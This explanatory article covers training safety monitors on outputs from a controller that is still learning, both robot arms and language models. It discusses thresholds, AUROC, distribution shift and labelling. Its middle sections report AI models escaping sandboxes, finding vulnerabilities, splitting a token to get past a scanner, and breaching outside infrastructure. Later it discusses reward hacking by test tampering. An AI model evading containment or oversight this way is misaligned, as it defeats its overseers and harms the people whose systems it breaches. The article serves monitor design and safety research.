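# Training a safety monitor on the outputs of a controller that is still learning

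## What is a safety monitor, and what does it mean to build one early?

A safety monitor is a component that runs beside an automated system, scores how dangerous the system's current situation or next action appears, and raises an alarm or intervenes when the score is too high. The monitored system, called the controller or often the "policy", can be a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards by trial and error), the software that drives a robot, or a language model that chooses what to write or which tool to use. The monitor has its own weights and training data, and is usually much smaller than the controller. Engineers add one because testing before release cannot find every dangerous case. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *SMARLA*, their monitor for reinforcement-learning agents. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning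 and Verification* (2026) likewise separates methods that verify a policy before deployment from monitors that keep checking it while it runs.

A robot arm learning to stack drinking glasses might knock most of them over in its first days of training and build a tower of five some weeks later. The training software periodically saves a copy of the controller, called a checkpoint. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the first movement to the finished tower or the broken glass. A monitor for this arm could take in the camera image and estimate the probability that this particular controller, from this position, will eventually break a glass. This kind of model is called a failure predictor. If it comes from reinforcement-learning methods and scores a state and an action together by the chance of later failure, it is usually called a safety critic.

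Most developers train the controller before they build the monitor. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) trains the robot policy first, runs it on cases where it should do well, and uses the successful rollouts (50 for each simulated task, 10 for a real robot that pushes a chair) to set the monitor's alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues followed the same order on Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They trained the agent until it lasted 193 of 200 time steps on average, then recorded 2,200 episodes to train the monitor.

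An early monitor is trained before the controller is competent, on data from the controller's early checkpoints, so that it is in place for the rest of the controller's training. It is called a frozen monitor if its weights and alarm threshold then stay fixed while the controller changes.

### The steps of the early build

Developers can build a monitor early by following the steps that *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses for finished robot policies. These policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands.

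The first step is to collect data by picking a checkpoint, say the arm after two days, when one attempt in five succeeds, and recording 200 attempts. The log includes whatever the monitor may need later. Gu and colleagues store the observations, the controller's internal features and its actions at every decision. The 200 attempts yield about 40 successes and 160 failures. That is a high proportion of failures for the field, where competent controllers yield few (215 of the 2,200 Cart-Pole episodes were unsafe).

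Each rollout usually gets a single label, 1 for failure and 0 for success, which doesn't record when things went wrong. A robot can fail at its task without causing harm. In the Cart-Pole study, a fallen pole ends the episode, but only a cart that runs too far from the centre of the track counts as a safety violation. An arm that leaves a glass standing on the table has only failed at its task, whereas breaking the glass does harm. Most robot monitors learn from labels of task failure, so they are safety monitors only to the extent that task failure and harm coincide. The two probably coincide less for an arm that is still learning, because it fails in many harmless ways.

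Then the developers fit the monitor. Labeling a whole rollout with its outcome is a problem because the first seconds of a failed attempt look much like the first seconds of a good one. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) copies the outcome onto every step and relies on training to resolve the ambiguity. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that rises during a failed rollout. At step *t* of a failed rollout with *T* steps, the target is *t*/(*T* − 1), which is 0 at the first frame and 1 at the last. In a successful rollout, it stays at 0.

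The monitor now outputs scores, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers the alarm. Huang and colleagues hold back *n* successful rollouts, record the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from low to high. They choose a tolerable false-positive rate α (the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm) and set the threshold at the peak in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the arm's developers hold back 19 of their 40 successes and accept α = 0.15, the threshold is the 17th lowest peak. A new successful rollout will then exceed it with a probability of at most 15%. Agia proves a similar bound. Both bounds require new rollouts to come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Rollouts from a later checkpoint don't meet this requirement, so the bounds no longer apply, although false alarms may not become more frequent.

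Last, the monitor stays on while training continues, and a model of the arm as it was on day two scores the arm on days three, ten and thirty.

### What a monitor can read and what it can do

The monitor in the example takes observations as input. Liu and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for robots. A general-purpose image network turns the camera views into features, and a small trained network turns the features into a risk score. Everything may look fine on camera until the hand moves, so they added a second network that takes both the features and the proposed action, predicts the features after that action, and passes the prediction to the same scoring layer. In the glass example, the second network would let the monitor give a bad score to a hand that is still well placed but about to swing the wrong way.

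Huang and colleagues' monitor uses only the robot's proposed actions, without camera images. The robot plans a short run of movements and replans before finishing it, so consecutive plans overlap in time. The monitor measures how much the overlapping parts differ and how large the commanded movements are, then converts these two numbers into a probability of failure using only about 24,000 parameters.

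A monitor for a language model often reads text. Anthropic, an AI company, uses separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers to screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the running cost when the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku guards the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their cheaper alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier, often linear, that reads the numbers inside the guarded network as it processes the prompt. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size and added almost no computation, although nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to robots, using a network of one or two layers to read the controller's last hidden layer. The values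 in that layer depend closely on the controller's weights, so further training can change them even when the scene in front of the robot stays the same.

The mildest response to an alarm is a warning. The Cart-Pole monitor only predicts a violation and leaves others to respond, for example by handing control to a human driver or applying the emergency brake. A blocker goes further and stops a proposed action before it takes effect. The bluntest version on a robot is the protective stop in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), where the alarm sets the motion command to zero and the joint brakes lock the arm, leaving the task unfinished.

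The alarm can also switch control to a backup. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares two backups, and its figures suggest how often a sensitive trigger would intervene unnecessarily. In 400 test runs without intervention, the monitor caught all 208 failures but also fired on 18% of the successful runs, ranging from 3% on one task to 37% on another.

Intervention also has the less visible drawback of leaving the rollout without a trustworthy label, because once the brakes lock, nobody finds out whether the glass would have fallen. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of a monitor that learns from outcomes. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by letting every episode run to its end after the alarm.

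### Ranking and threshold

A monitor must score failures higher than successes and, separately, have a sensible alarm threshold. AUROC measures the first. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The two versions of the monitor by Gu and colleagues averaged 0.81 and 0.82 in simulation on tasks from their training data, and 0.77 and 0.78 on other tasks, always with a controller that had stopped learning.

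Here are ten invented rollouts of the glass-stacking arm. The monitor raises an alarm at any score above 0.50. In the last two columns, every score is 0.25 higher. A later checkpoint could raise the scores like this if, for instance, the arm now moves faster and the monitor gives faster motion a higher score.

| Rollout | Outcome | Score | Alarm? | Score + 0.25 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
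| 1 | success | 0.10 | no | 0.35 | no |
| 2 | success | 0.22 | no | 0.47 | no |
| 3 | success | 0.28 | no | 0.53 | yes |
| 4 | success | 0.33 | no | 0.58 | yes |
| 5 | success | 0.36 | no | 0.61 | yes |
| 6 | success | 0.52 | yes | 0.77 | yes |
| 7 | failure | 0.42 | no | 0.67 | yes |
| 8 | failure | 0.58 | yes | 0.83 | yes |
| 9 | failure | 0.64 | yes | 0.89 | yes |
| 10 | failure | 0.70 | yes | 0.95 | yes |

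Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 23 of them (the exception is rollout 7 against rollout 6), so AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. Adding 0.25 to every score doesn't change the order within any pair, so AUROC stays the same. But false alarms go from one to four, and the false-positive rate from 17% to 67%. The monitor also catches rollout 7, which it missed before. A new threshold of 0.75 would restore exactly the original alarms.

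The Cart-Pole study contains a real case similar to this. Its monitor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose average gives the probability of a violation and whose disagreement gives a confidence interval around it. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried three alarm rules on the same forest and the same 1,000 episodes. The first rule raised the alarm when the top of the interval passed 50%, the second when the average did, and the third when the bottom did. The rules produced 11, 2 and 0 false alarms, respectively. The alarm came at step 41 on average under the first rule and at step 57 under the third.

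Bad ranking is harder to repair, because no threshold can change the order of the scores. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. A frozen monitor fitted to ten runs of one task reached an AUROC of 0.62 on that task. On a second task, with a version of the model fine-tuned for it, the AUROC was 0.536. The monitor was already weak on the first task, as expected with only ten runs, and for one of the four models the switch barely changed the AUROC (0.582 before, 0.581 after). The comparison also only partly resembles building a monitor early, because it switches between models fine-tuned for different tasks instead of following one model through its training.

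AUROC can also make a monitor look better than it is. Failed attempts often run until time is up while successful ones finish sooner, so elapsed time alone separates the two very well. In one simulated test suite, Jadhav and colleagues found that it flagged every failure at a false-positive rate of about 10%. When they compared scores only up to the length of the shortest success, the AUROC for elapsed time dropped to 0.5. AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A filter on a public chatbot has to work at very low false-positive rates, so Cunningham and colleagues measure theirs only at rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight.

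### On-policy data and distribution shift

On-policy data are data that the monitored controller produced itself. The 200 rollouts from day two are on-policy for the arm as it was that day, but not for the arm on day thirty, which is less clumsy. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it later receives. New lighting or heavier glasses would cause a shift with any controller, but a controller that is still learning causes one even when the room and the glasses stay the same.

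The controller can then reach situations the monitor never saw. On day two the arm hardly ever got as far as a third glass, but by day thirty it spends much of its time above the fourth and fifth. The monitor's scores there are extrapolations and may be too high or too low. Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous is a poor solution. Agia tested three monitors that score a situation by its distance from known successful ones, on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the boxes changed size, all three monitors raised an alarm in every rollout, including the 41% in which the robots closed the box. The policy in that test was fixed, and the novelty came from the boxes. An improving controller would itself keep creating new situations, many of them harmless.

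The other problem is that the outcome of the same situation can change. Suppose a glass sits slightly tilted on the rim of the one below. On day two the arm loses eight such glasses out of ten, and a well-fitted monitor gives this picture a score of 0.8. By day thirty the arm has learned to nudge the glass straight and loses only one in ten, so a score of 0.8 is now a false alarm. A situation can also become more dangerous. If the arm has picked up speed, for example, a gap that used to be safe may now be too narrow. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images could flag the fifth glass, but it can't detect this kind of change, because the picture of the tilted glass is the same on both days.

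## Why not wait until the controller is competent?

The simplest way to avoid this mismatch is to build the monitor on day thirty, from what the arm does on day thirty. There are two possible reasons to start on day two instead. The first is that a controller can do damage while it trains, so something has to watch it before it is finished. That requires a working monitor early on, whatever data it was trained on. The second is that a competent controller fails so seldom that the monitor has few failures to learn from. That is a reason to train the monitor on the immature controller's outputs, even if nobody switches the monitor on until the controller is finished.

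### Harm during training

A robot arm that is still learning can break glasses from its first hour. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model-free agent, which learns from rewards without building a model of its surroundings, can learn to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. The paper defines a catastrophic action as one the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive very slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day.

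The language-model incidents of 2026 came from skill and persistence, not clumsiness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two cases from internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network, prevented this, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then published. In the other case, the model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it at run time. OpenAI suspended access, turned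 the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions.

A more serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI models running under reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to one highly capable internal model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A policy of building monitors only for finished products would therefore have left it without one. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two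 months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed.

In September, a model reached the live internet during training by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

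During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the monitoring recommendation as live monitoring with high recall (few missed cases), plus an alert that notifies someone on call and automatically pauses the run. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety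 case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

All this is good evidence that a model can cause trouble before release, but much weaker evidence for training a monitor on an immature model's outputs. Only the September case happened in training, and the July incident involved a model that was already highly capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If so, a frozen monitor built from a run's first checkpoints would be most out of date when the risk was greatest.

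The glass-stacking arm, by contrast, is most dangerous at the very start, before its developers have recorded any rollouts to train a monitor on. A monitor can't protect the arm while the monitor's first training data is being collected, so the arm needs another safeguard during that period. When Saunders and colleagues taught an agent to play the video game Pong, a person watched every frame for roughly the first four hours and blocked the forbidden moves. This only works if the controller acts slowly enough for a person to step in.

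Developers can also make training less dangerous. The arm could practise with plastic cups. It could also start by imitating human demonstrations, which makes its first attempts much safer, although Saunders and colleagues warn that later reinforcement learning can bring catastrophic behaviour back. Similarly, developers can train language models in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring in training than in deployment, because it is less certain then that the model will behave as intended. Since July it has no longer trusted sandboxing alone with highly capable models, and in September the model got out of an environment that should have been sealed.

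OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July to check whether its newer monitoring would have helped. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The company ran this test itself, with safeguards it had expanded after the incident, so the September alert is better evidence, though the model was already online by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to 20% of the inference compute (the computation spent on running the model) that it monitors.

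That system begins with activation probes and passes suspicious cases to other language models, which read the watched model's reasoning and tool use. A language model can do this review from written instructions, without having seen a recorded failure. The exposure argument therefore shows that some monitor is needed during training, but not where its training data should come from.

### The cost of waiting for failures

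The scarcity argument is about the data, and Saunders and colleagues reduced it to a formula. In their scheme, a person looks at each observation, which consists of the situation and the agent's proposed action, and marks it as catastrophic or safe. A classifier then learns to imitate the person's decisions. If *t* is the average time per label and *N* is the number of observations, the person spends

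*C* = *t* × *N*.

The classifier needs a certain number of catastrophes, *K*, before it becomes reliable. The person can't pick these out in advance and has to label everything in between as well. Write ρ for the number of observations per catastrophe, so that *N* = ρ × *K*. Then

*C* = *t* × ρ × *K*.

Saunders and colleagues assume that *t* can't fall below about 0.1 seconds, because people are slow. *K* depends on how hard the catastrophe is to recognise. ρ depends on the controller's skill and rises as the controller learns to avoid the catastrophe.

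In the Pong experiment, the researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. Labelling each observation took 0.8 seconds. Early in training, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophic examples, so labelling took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. After some 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Had the researchers started with an agent that careful, labelling would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock or 333 eight-hour working days.

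| Observations per catastrophe (ρ) | Observations to label | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | 19,920 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 12 million | 111 days |

The last row is an extrapolation, since nobody watched for the full 111 days. It assumes that 120 examples would still be enough, although a good player's rare mistakes may be more varied than a beginner's. It also assumes that a person has to look at every frame. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger. But this would require a component that calls the person back and never misses a new kind of catastrophe, which would already be most of the monitor they were trying to build.

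Software can sometimes label failures automatically, by detecting that a pole has fallen or a glass has broken. The main burden is then running the controller for long enough to collect them. Suppose that a robot arm takes two minutes per attempt at stacking glasses and that the monitor needs 160 failures. On day two, when four attempts in five fail, this takes 200 attempts, or just under seven hours. If only one attempt in a hundred fails by day thirty, it takes 16,000 attempts, or about 22 days without a break. A simulator running a thousand copies at once would finish those attempts in about half an hour. A shortage of failures matters most when people supply the labels or the controller has a physical body.

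It also matters only if the finished controller is reliable, and many aren't. The trained Cart-Pole agent still broke its safety limit in about one episode in ten, and the robots in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* failed in about half of their test runs. Developers with controllers like these can wait and still record the failures they need.

The formula can even count against an early start, because ρ is also high when a controller is too weak to get into trouble. Saunders and colleagues give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. They estimated that the learning algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, which would mean at least a year of watching. The GitHub case was similar. OpenAI's earlier models did not look for a way around the problem for long. They found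 no vulnerability and gave up on that part of the task, so their runs would have given a monitor no successful escape to learn from.

### Other sources of training data

A developer who waits has many successful runs to train on, and some monitors need only those. Agia built one called Sentinel. Its first part checks whether the robot's overlapping plans agree, much as the monitor of Huang and colleagues does. Its second part uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to detect when the robot has stopped making progress on its task. The second part is necessary because a robot can carry out a bad plan steadily. Neither part requires recorded failures. FAIL-Detect and FIPER, two robot failure detectors from 2025, also learn only from successes.

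Training a detector on successes alone suits a competent controller much better than an immature one, since the arm's few successes on day two are probably untidy. The weakness of this approach is that successes don't show what harm looks like. The detector may flag harmless novelty, as with Agia's resized boxes, and it has no basis for distinguishing a broken glass from one the arm leaves standing on the table.

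Developers can also produce failures on purpose by making a competent controller worse. They could add noise to the arm's motor commands, loosen its grip or cover part of the camera. They would then get failures at the fourth and fifth glass, which the arm on day two hardly ever reached. But these failures include signs of the sabotage. Noise in the motor commands makes the arm tremble before it drops anything, so the monitor may learn to detect trembling and then miss failures where a steady arm misjudges a distance.

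A controller that seeks out failure avoids the trembling. Saunders and colleagues rewarded a Pong agent for entering the forbidden zone, though they did this to test a monitor, not to supply training data. They also proposed agents that explore aggressively at first, causing many catastrophes early, which lowers ρ. In related work, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. Its September guidelines recommend running such attacks with checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis. The aim is to find holes in the containment, but the transcripts could presumably train a monitor as well. They would show what a model does when told to escape, which may differ from what it does when escaping merely helps with a task.

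Failures in simulation are harmless and use few resources, but the lessons carry over only if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough. Saunders and colleagues thought in 2017 that this would take advances in both simulation and transfer. They were most doubtful about simulating tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because it is hard to predict how people will change their behaviour in response to an AI system.

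Developers of language-model agents can replay a failure by rebuilding the software environment in which it happened. OpenAI did this for its long-running model and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to stop. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour, and developers can only replay a failure that has really happened.

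The remaining option is to borrow examples from another task. Martin and Roger (2026) tested this in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* with Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. They trained the models to read a transcript and answer a yes-or-no question with a single digit. One training set held 50,000 synthetic conversations, labeled by whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. Martin and Roger then gave the models records of AI agents at work and asked a new question, whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested.

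Training on the cyber conversations alone produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. As a made-up example, if training on agent records raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on the cyber conversations would raise it to 0.89. Adding cyber conversations to the agent records also helped, and performance was still improving when the mixture contained 14 cyber examples for every agent record. So a developer with only a few failures from a competent controller may be able to improve the monitor considerably by adding many examples from another source.

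Borrowed data about cyber harm, the subject closest to the target, transferred best. The models also sometimes learned a different rule from the one in the question. Those trained to spot cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing". In "sticking", a model kept applying its old rule after the question changed. When they asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes to the harmful requests it had learned to recognise. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both faults and reduced the monitor's accuracy only slightly.

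These monitors read text, which probably explains much of their success. A command that deletes someone's files looks similar in many settings, and the developer can describe the danger in words. The arm's camera features and motor commands have no such common format, and an activation probe is tied to one network. Examples from other tasks will probably help those monitors less.

### When early outputs are the better source

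Early outputs are most useful for teaching the monitor about mistakes that beginners make constantly and experts almost never make, as long as the mistake looks the same in both. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong is a good example, because a paddle near the bottom of the screen is in the wrong place no matter who moves it. Letting a glass slip by gripping it too loosely may be another. Collapses at the fifth glass don't fit, and neither do sandbox escapes that only a persistent model finds.

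Training on early outputs also makes sense only when other sources of failures are poor. A developer can get failures elsewhere if a good simulator exists, or if the monitor reads text and a related dataset is available. A finished controller that still fails one time in ten can also supply them. Early outputs are more useful when a person has to judge each case, or when the controller is a physical machine that takes weeks to produce another hundred failures. Even then, someone has to keep the early failures from doing serious harm, for example by having a robot practice with plastic cups or by keeping a hand on the stop button.

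A developer who can't yet tell which situation applies can record the early rollouts and decide later whether to train on them. For the arm, 200 attempts from day two take less than seven hours to collect. If the developer doesn't keep them, they will have to retrain the arm from scratch to get similar attempts, or wait for the skilled arm to fail.

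## What does the monitor see while the controller is immature?

Recordings from day two would mostly show beginner's mistakes early in the task, such as dropped glasses and collapsed towers of two. Some movements would be random, because reinforcement-learning software usually makes a controller try random actions to learn which ones earn a reward. If the developers pool rollouts from several checkpoints, the data also mix several levels of skill. The fully trained arm fails less often and later, when the tower is taller and the arm has moved normally for a long time.

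A simplified example shows how lopsided the early data are. Suppose that a tower takes five placements, an attempt ends at the first mistake, and every placement is equally hard. A beginner gets each one right half of the time and an expert 95% of the time. On average, 320 attempts would end like this:

| Where the attempt ends | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Glass 1 | 160 | 16 |
| Glass 2 | 80 | 15 |
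| Glass 3 | 40 | 14 |
| Glass 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Glass 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Finished tower | 10 | 248 |

The beginner has 310 failures, 240 of them at the first two glasses, while the expert's 72 failures are spread almost evenly across all five. The beginner fails at the fifth glass 10 times, nearly as often as the expert, so early data can include the late stages of a task. But those 10 cases would have little effect on training, and the beginner may drop the fifth glass for different reasons than the expert does.

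This narrowness arises in tasks where a controller must do well early on to reach the later situations. A language model that answers separate maths questions gets the hardest question no matter how weak it is. A weak agent can even get into trouble in more places than a strong one. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that the smallest language-model agent did irreversible damage on seven tasks, while each of the four most capable did so on only one. The most capable model did damage in about 16% of runs of that task, so a single run would miss the problem about 84% of the time. Recording 160 cases would take about 1,000 runs, and all the cases would come from the same task. The smallest model would supply more varied examples. However, the models differed in family and training as well as in capability, so a single model might not follow the same pattern as it trains.

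### Erratic and steady failures

Failures also differ in how the robot behaves. Agia separates erratic failures, in which the robot keeps changing its plan, from task-progress failures, in which it acts consistently but doesn't complete the task. For example, it may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. Agia and six co-authors first published this division in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), along with Sentinel, which has a separate part to detect each kind.

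STAC is the detector for erratic failures. The robot policies it monitors draw each plan from a probability distribution, so two plans can differ by chance even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans at each decision and measures its distance from the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. It adds up these distances during the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful rollouts.

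For steady failures, a vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. The model needs the video, since GPT-4o classified every rollout as a failure when Agia gave it a single image of the box-closing task. GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something.

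On the box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes, while GPT-4o caught 77% of the failures. When Agia changed the conditions so that the robots mostly failed steadily, STAC's detection rate fell to 44%. Combining STAC with a vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% and the false-positive rate by 7 percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, GPT-4o caught 9, and together they caught all 10 with one false alarm in 10 successes. Both the simulations and this small hardware test support using separate detectors.

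Early data probably contain too many erratic failures, at least when the controller learns by reinforcement learning and explores at random. This is an inference, because Agia tested finished policies and did not compare checkpoints. Some immature controllers may instead fail steadily. A policy that has only begun to imitate human demonstrations may make much the same average movement in every scene, and a reinforcement-learning agent that loses points for every broken glass may learn to keep still.

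Random movement wouldn't necessarily trigger STAC either. If an early controller's policy is equally random at every decision, both batches of plans are widely scattered and statistically similar, so the distance between them is small. The monitor of Huang and colleagues compares single plans, so it would register a large disagreement for the same controller.

### The mistakes of weak and strong language models

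In an older example, developers deliberately cut a generator's training short before a checker learned from its outputs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a version of GPT-3 on about 7,500 school maths problems for only two passes. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier chose one. This improved the results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

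Generator training stopped after two passes to keep the solutions varied. With more training, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its guesses covered fewer possibilities. The experiment gives good reason to collect varied samples, but it doesn't test an early monitor on a more capable successor, because the verifier judged the same generator that had supplied its training data.

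Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. This suggests a risk for a monitor trained on an immature controller, because coarse signs of error may disappear as the controller improves.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this with 15 language models on 12 sets of problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model served as both generator and verifier. The verifier read a solution without knowing the correct answer, wrote an assessment and gave a verdict. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly all verifiers and in all three subjects. To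 make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Looking at individual solutions, Zhou and colleagues saw that those from weaker models more often contained errors visible on the surface, such as a contradiction between two lines. Stronger models' wrong solutions tended to carry an early mistake, such as a forgotten case, through an otherwise consistent argument. The researchers then had a separate language model look for surface errors in a larger sample, and it found fewer in solutions from more capable models.

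Verifiers also accepted slightly more of the correct solutions from strong generators. As a generator improves, a fixed verifier would therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the errors. With the tilted glass, by contrast, the arm's new skill turned a correct warning into a false alarm. The total number of missed errors can still fall if the stronger generator makes far fewer of them. If the weaker generator gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the verifier misses 32% of these errors, 16 get through. If the stronger one gets 10 wrong and the verifier misses 83%, about 8 get through.

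The generators were different models, not checkpoints of one model, and the verifiers were general-purpose models not trained on a weak generator's output. A small monitor trained only on an immature controller's surface errors might do worse on the errors of a mature one. A larger monitor would not necessarily solve the problem. In the same experiments, more capable verifiers were generally more accurate, but GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank with stronger generators because both verifiers missed more of the errors.

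### Labels, and the outcomes that blocking hides

A person labelled the frames in the Pong experiment, but software or another language model often does the labelling. Cobbe and colleagues' software checked only the final answer, so it marked solutions with wrong reasoning as correct if the answer was right. A monitor that can check only final answers would also accept these solutions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) focuses on right answers reached through wrong reasoning, using difficult physics questions that three models answered correctly 65% of the time.

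Lucky successes are probably more common in early data. Suppose a model answers questions with four options each and guesses whenever it doesn't know. If it knows 10% of the answers, it guesses another 22.5% correctly, so 69% of its correct answers are luck. If it knows 90%, only about 3% of its correct answers are luck. A beginner's finished tower may include a glass that nearly slipped, and from a label based on the finished tower, the monitor would learn that the loose grip was safe.

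A language model that assigns the labels can introduce its own misconceptions into them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an expensive frontier model praised a bug in a program that handled time intervals. The model solved the task itself in only one of three attempts, and its own programs contained variants of the same bug. A cheaper model solved the task in all three attempts and was harder to fool. Testing the judge on the task cost pennies, and developers could run the same test before letting a model label thousands of rollouts.

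A frozen monitor keeps the errors in its labels, such as the mislabelled frames in Saunders and colleagues' experiment with the video game *Road Runner*. It never receives the later data that could correct an unlucky early label. It also keeps labels that were right when the controller was a beginner but are wrong once it is an expert, as with the tilted glass.

Labelling every moment of a failed rollout as a failure may be a smaller source of error than one would expect. Huang and colleagues compared it with a label that rises gradually towards the end, and neither was better overall. The rising label increased the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.874 to 0.915 for one robot policy, but lowered the AUROC in the first quarter of the rollout from 0.765 to 0.735 for another.

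Failure and harm are harder to tell apart. A beginner at programming often tries to fix a bug and fails honestly. A more capable agent may pass the tests by tampering with them, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring). *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether language-model monitors could tell such exploits from honest failures. Each change to the small monitors' instructions either made them catch more exploits but flag more honest failures, or made them flag no honest failures but miss most exploits. A more capable monitor did considerably better, catching between 6 and 11 of 14 exploits with at most 3 false alarms in 35 cases, though the test covered only one environment and one strong monitor. A monitor trained only on a beginner's failures would have even less basis for telling tampering from incompetence, since its training data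 would include few examples of tampering.

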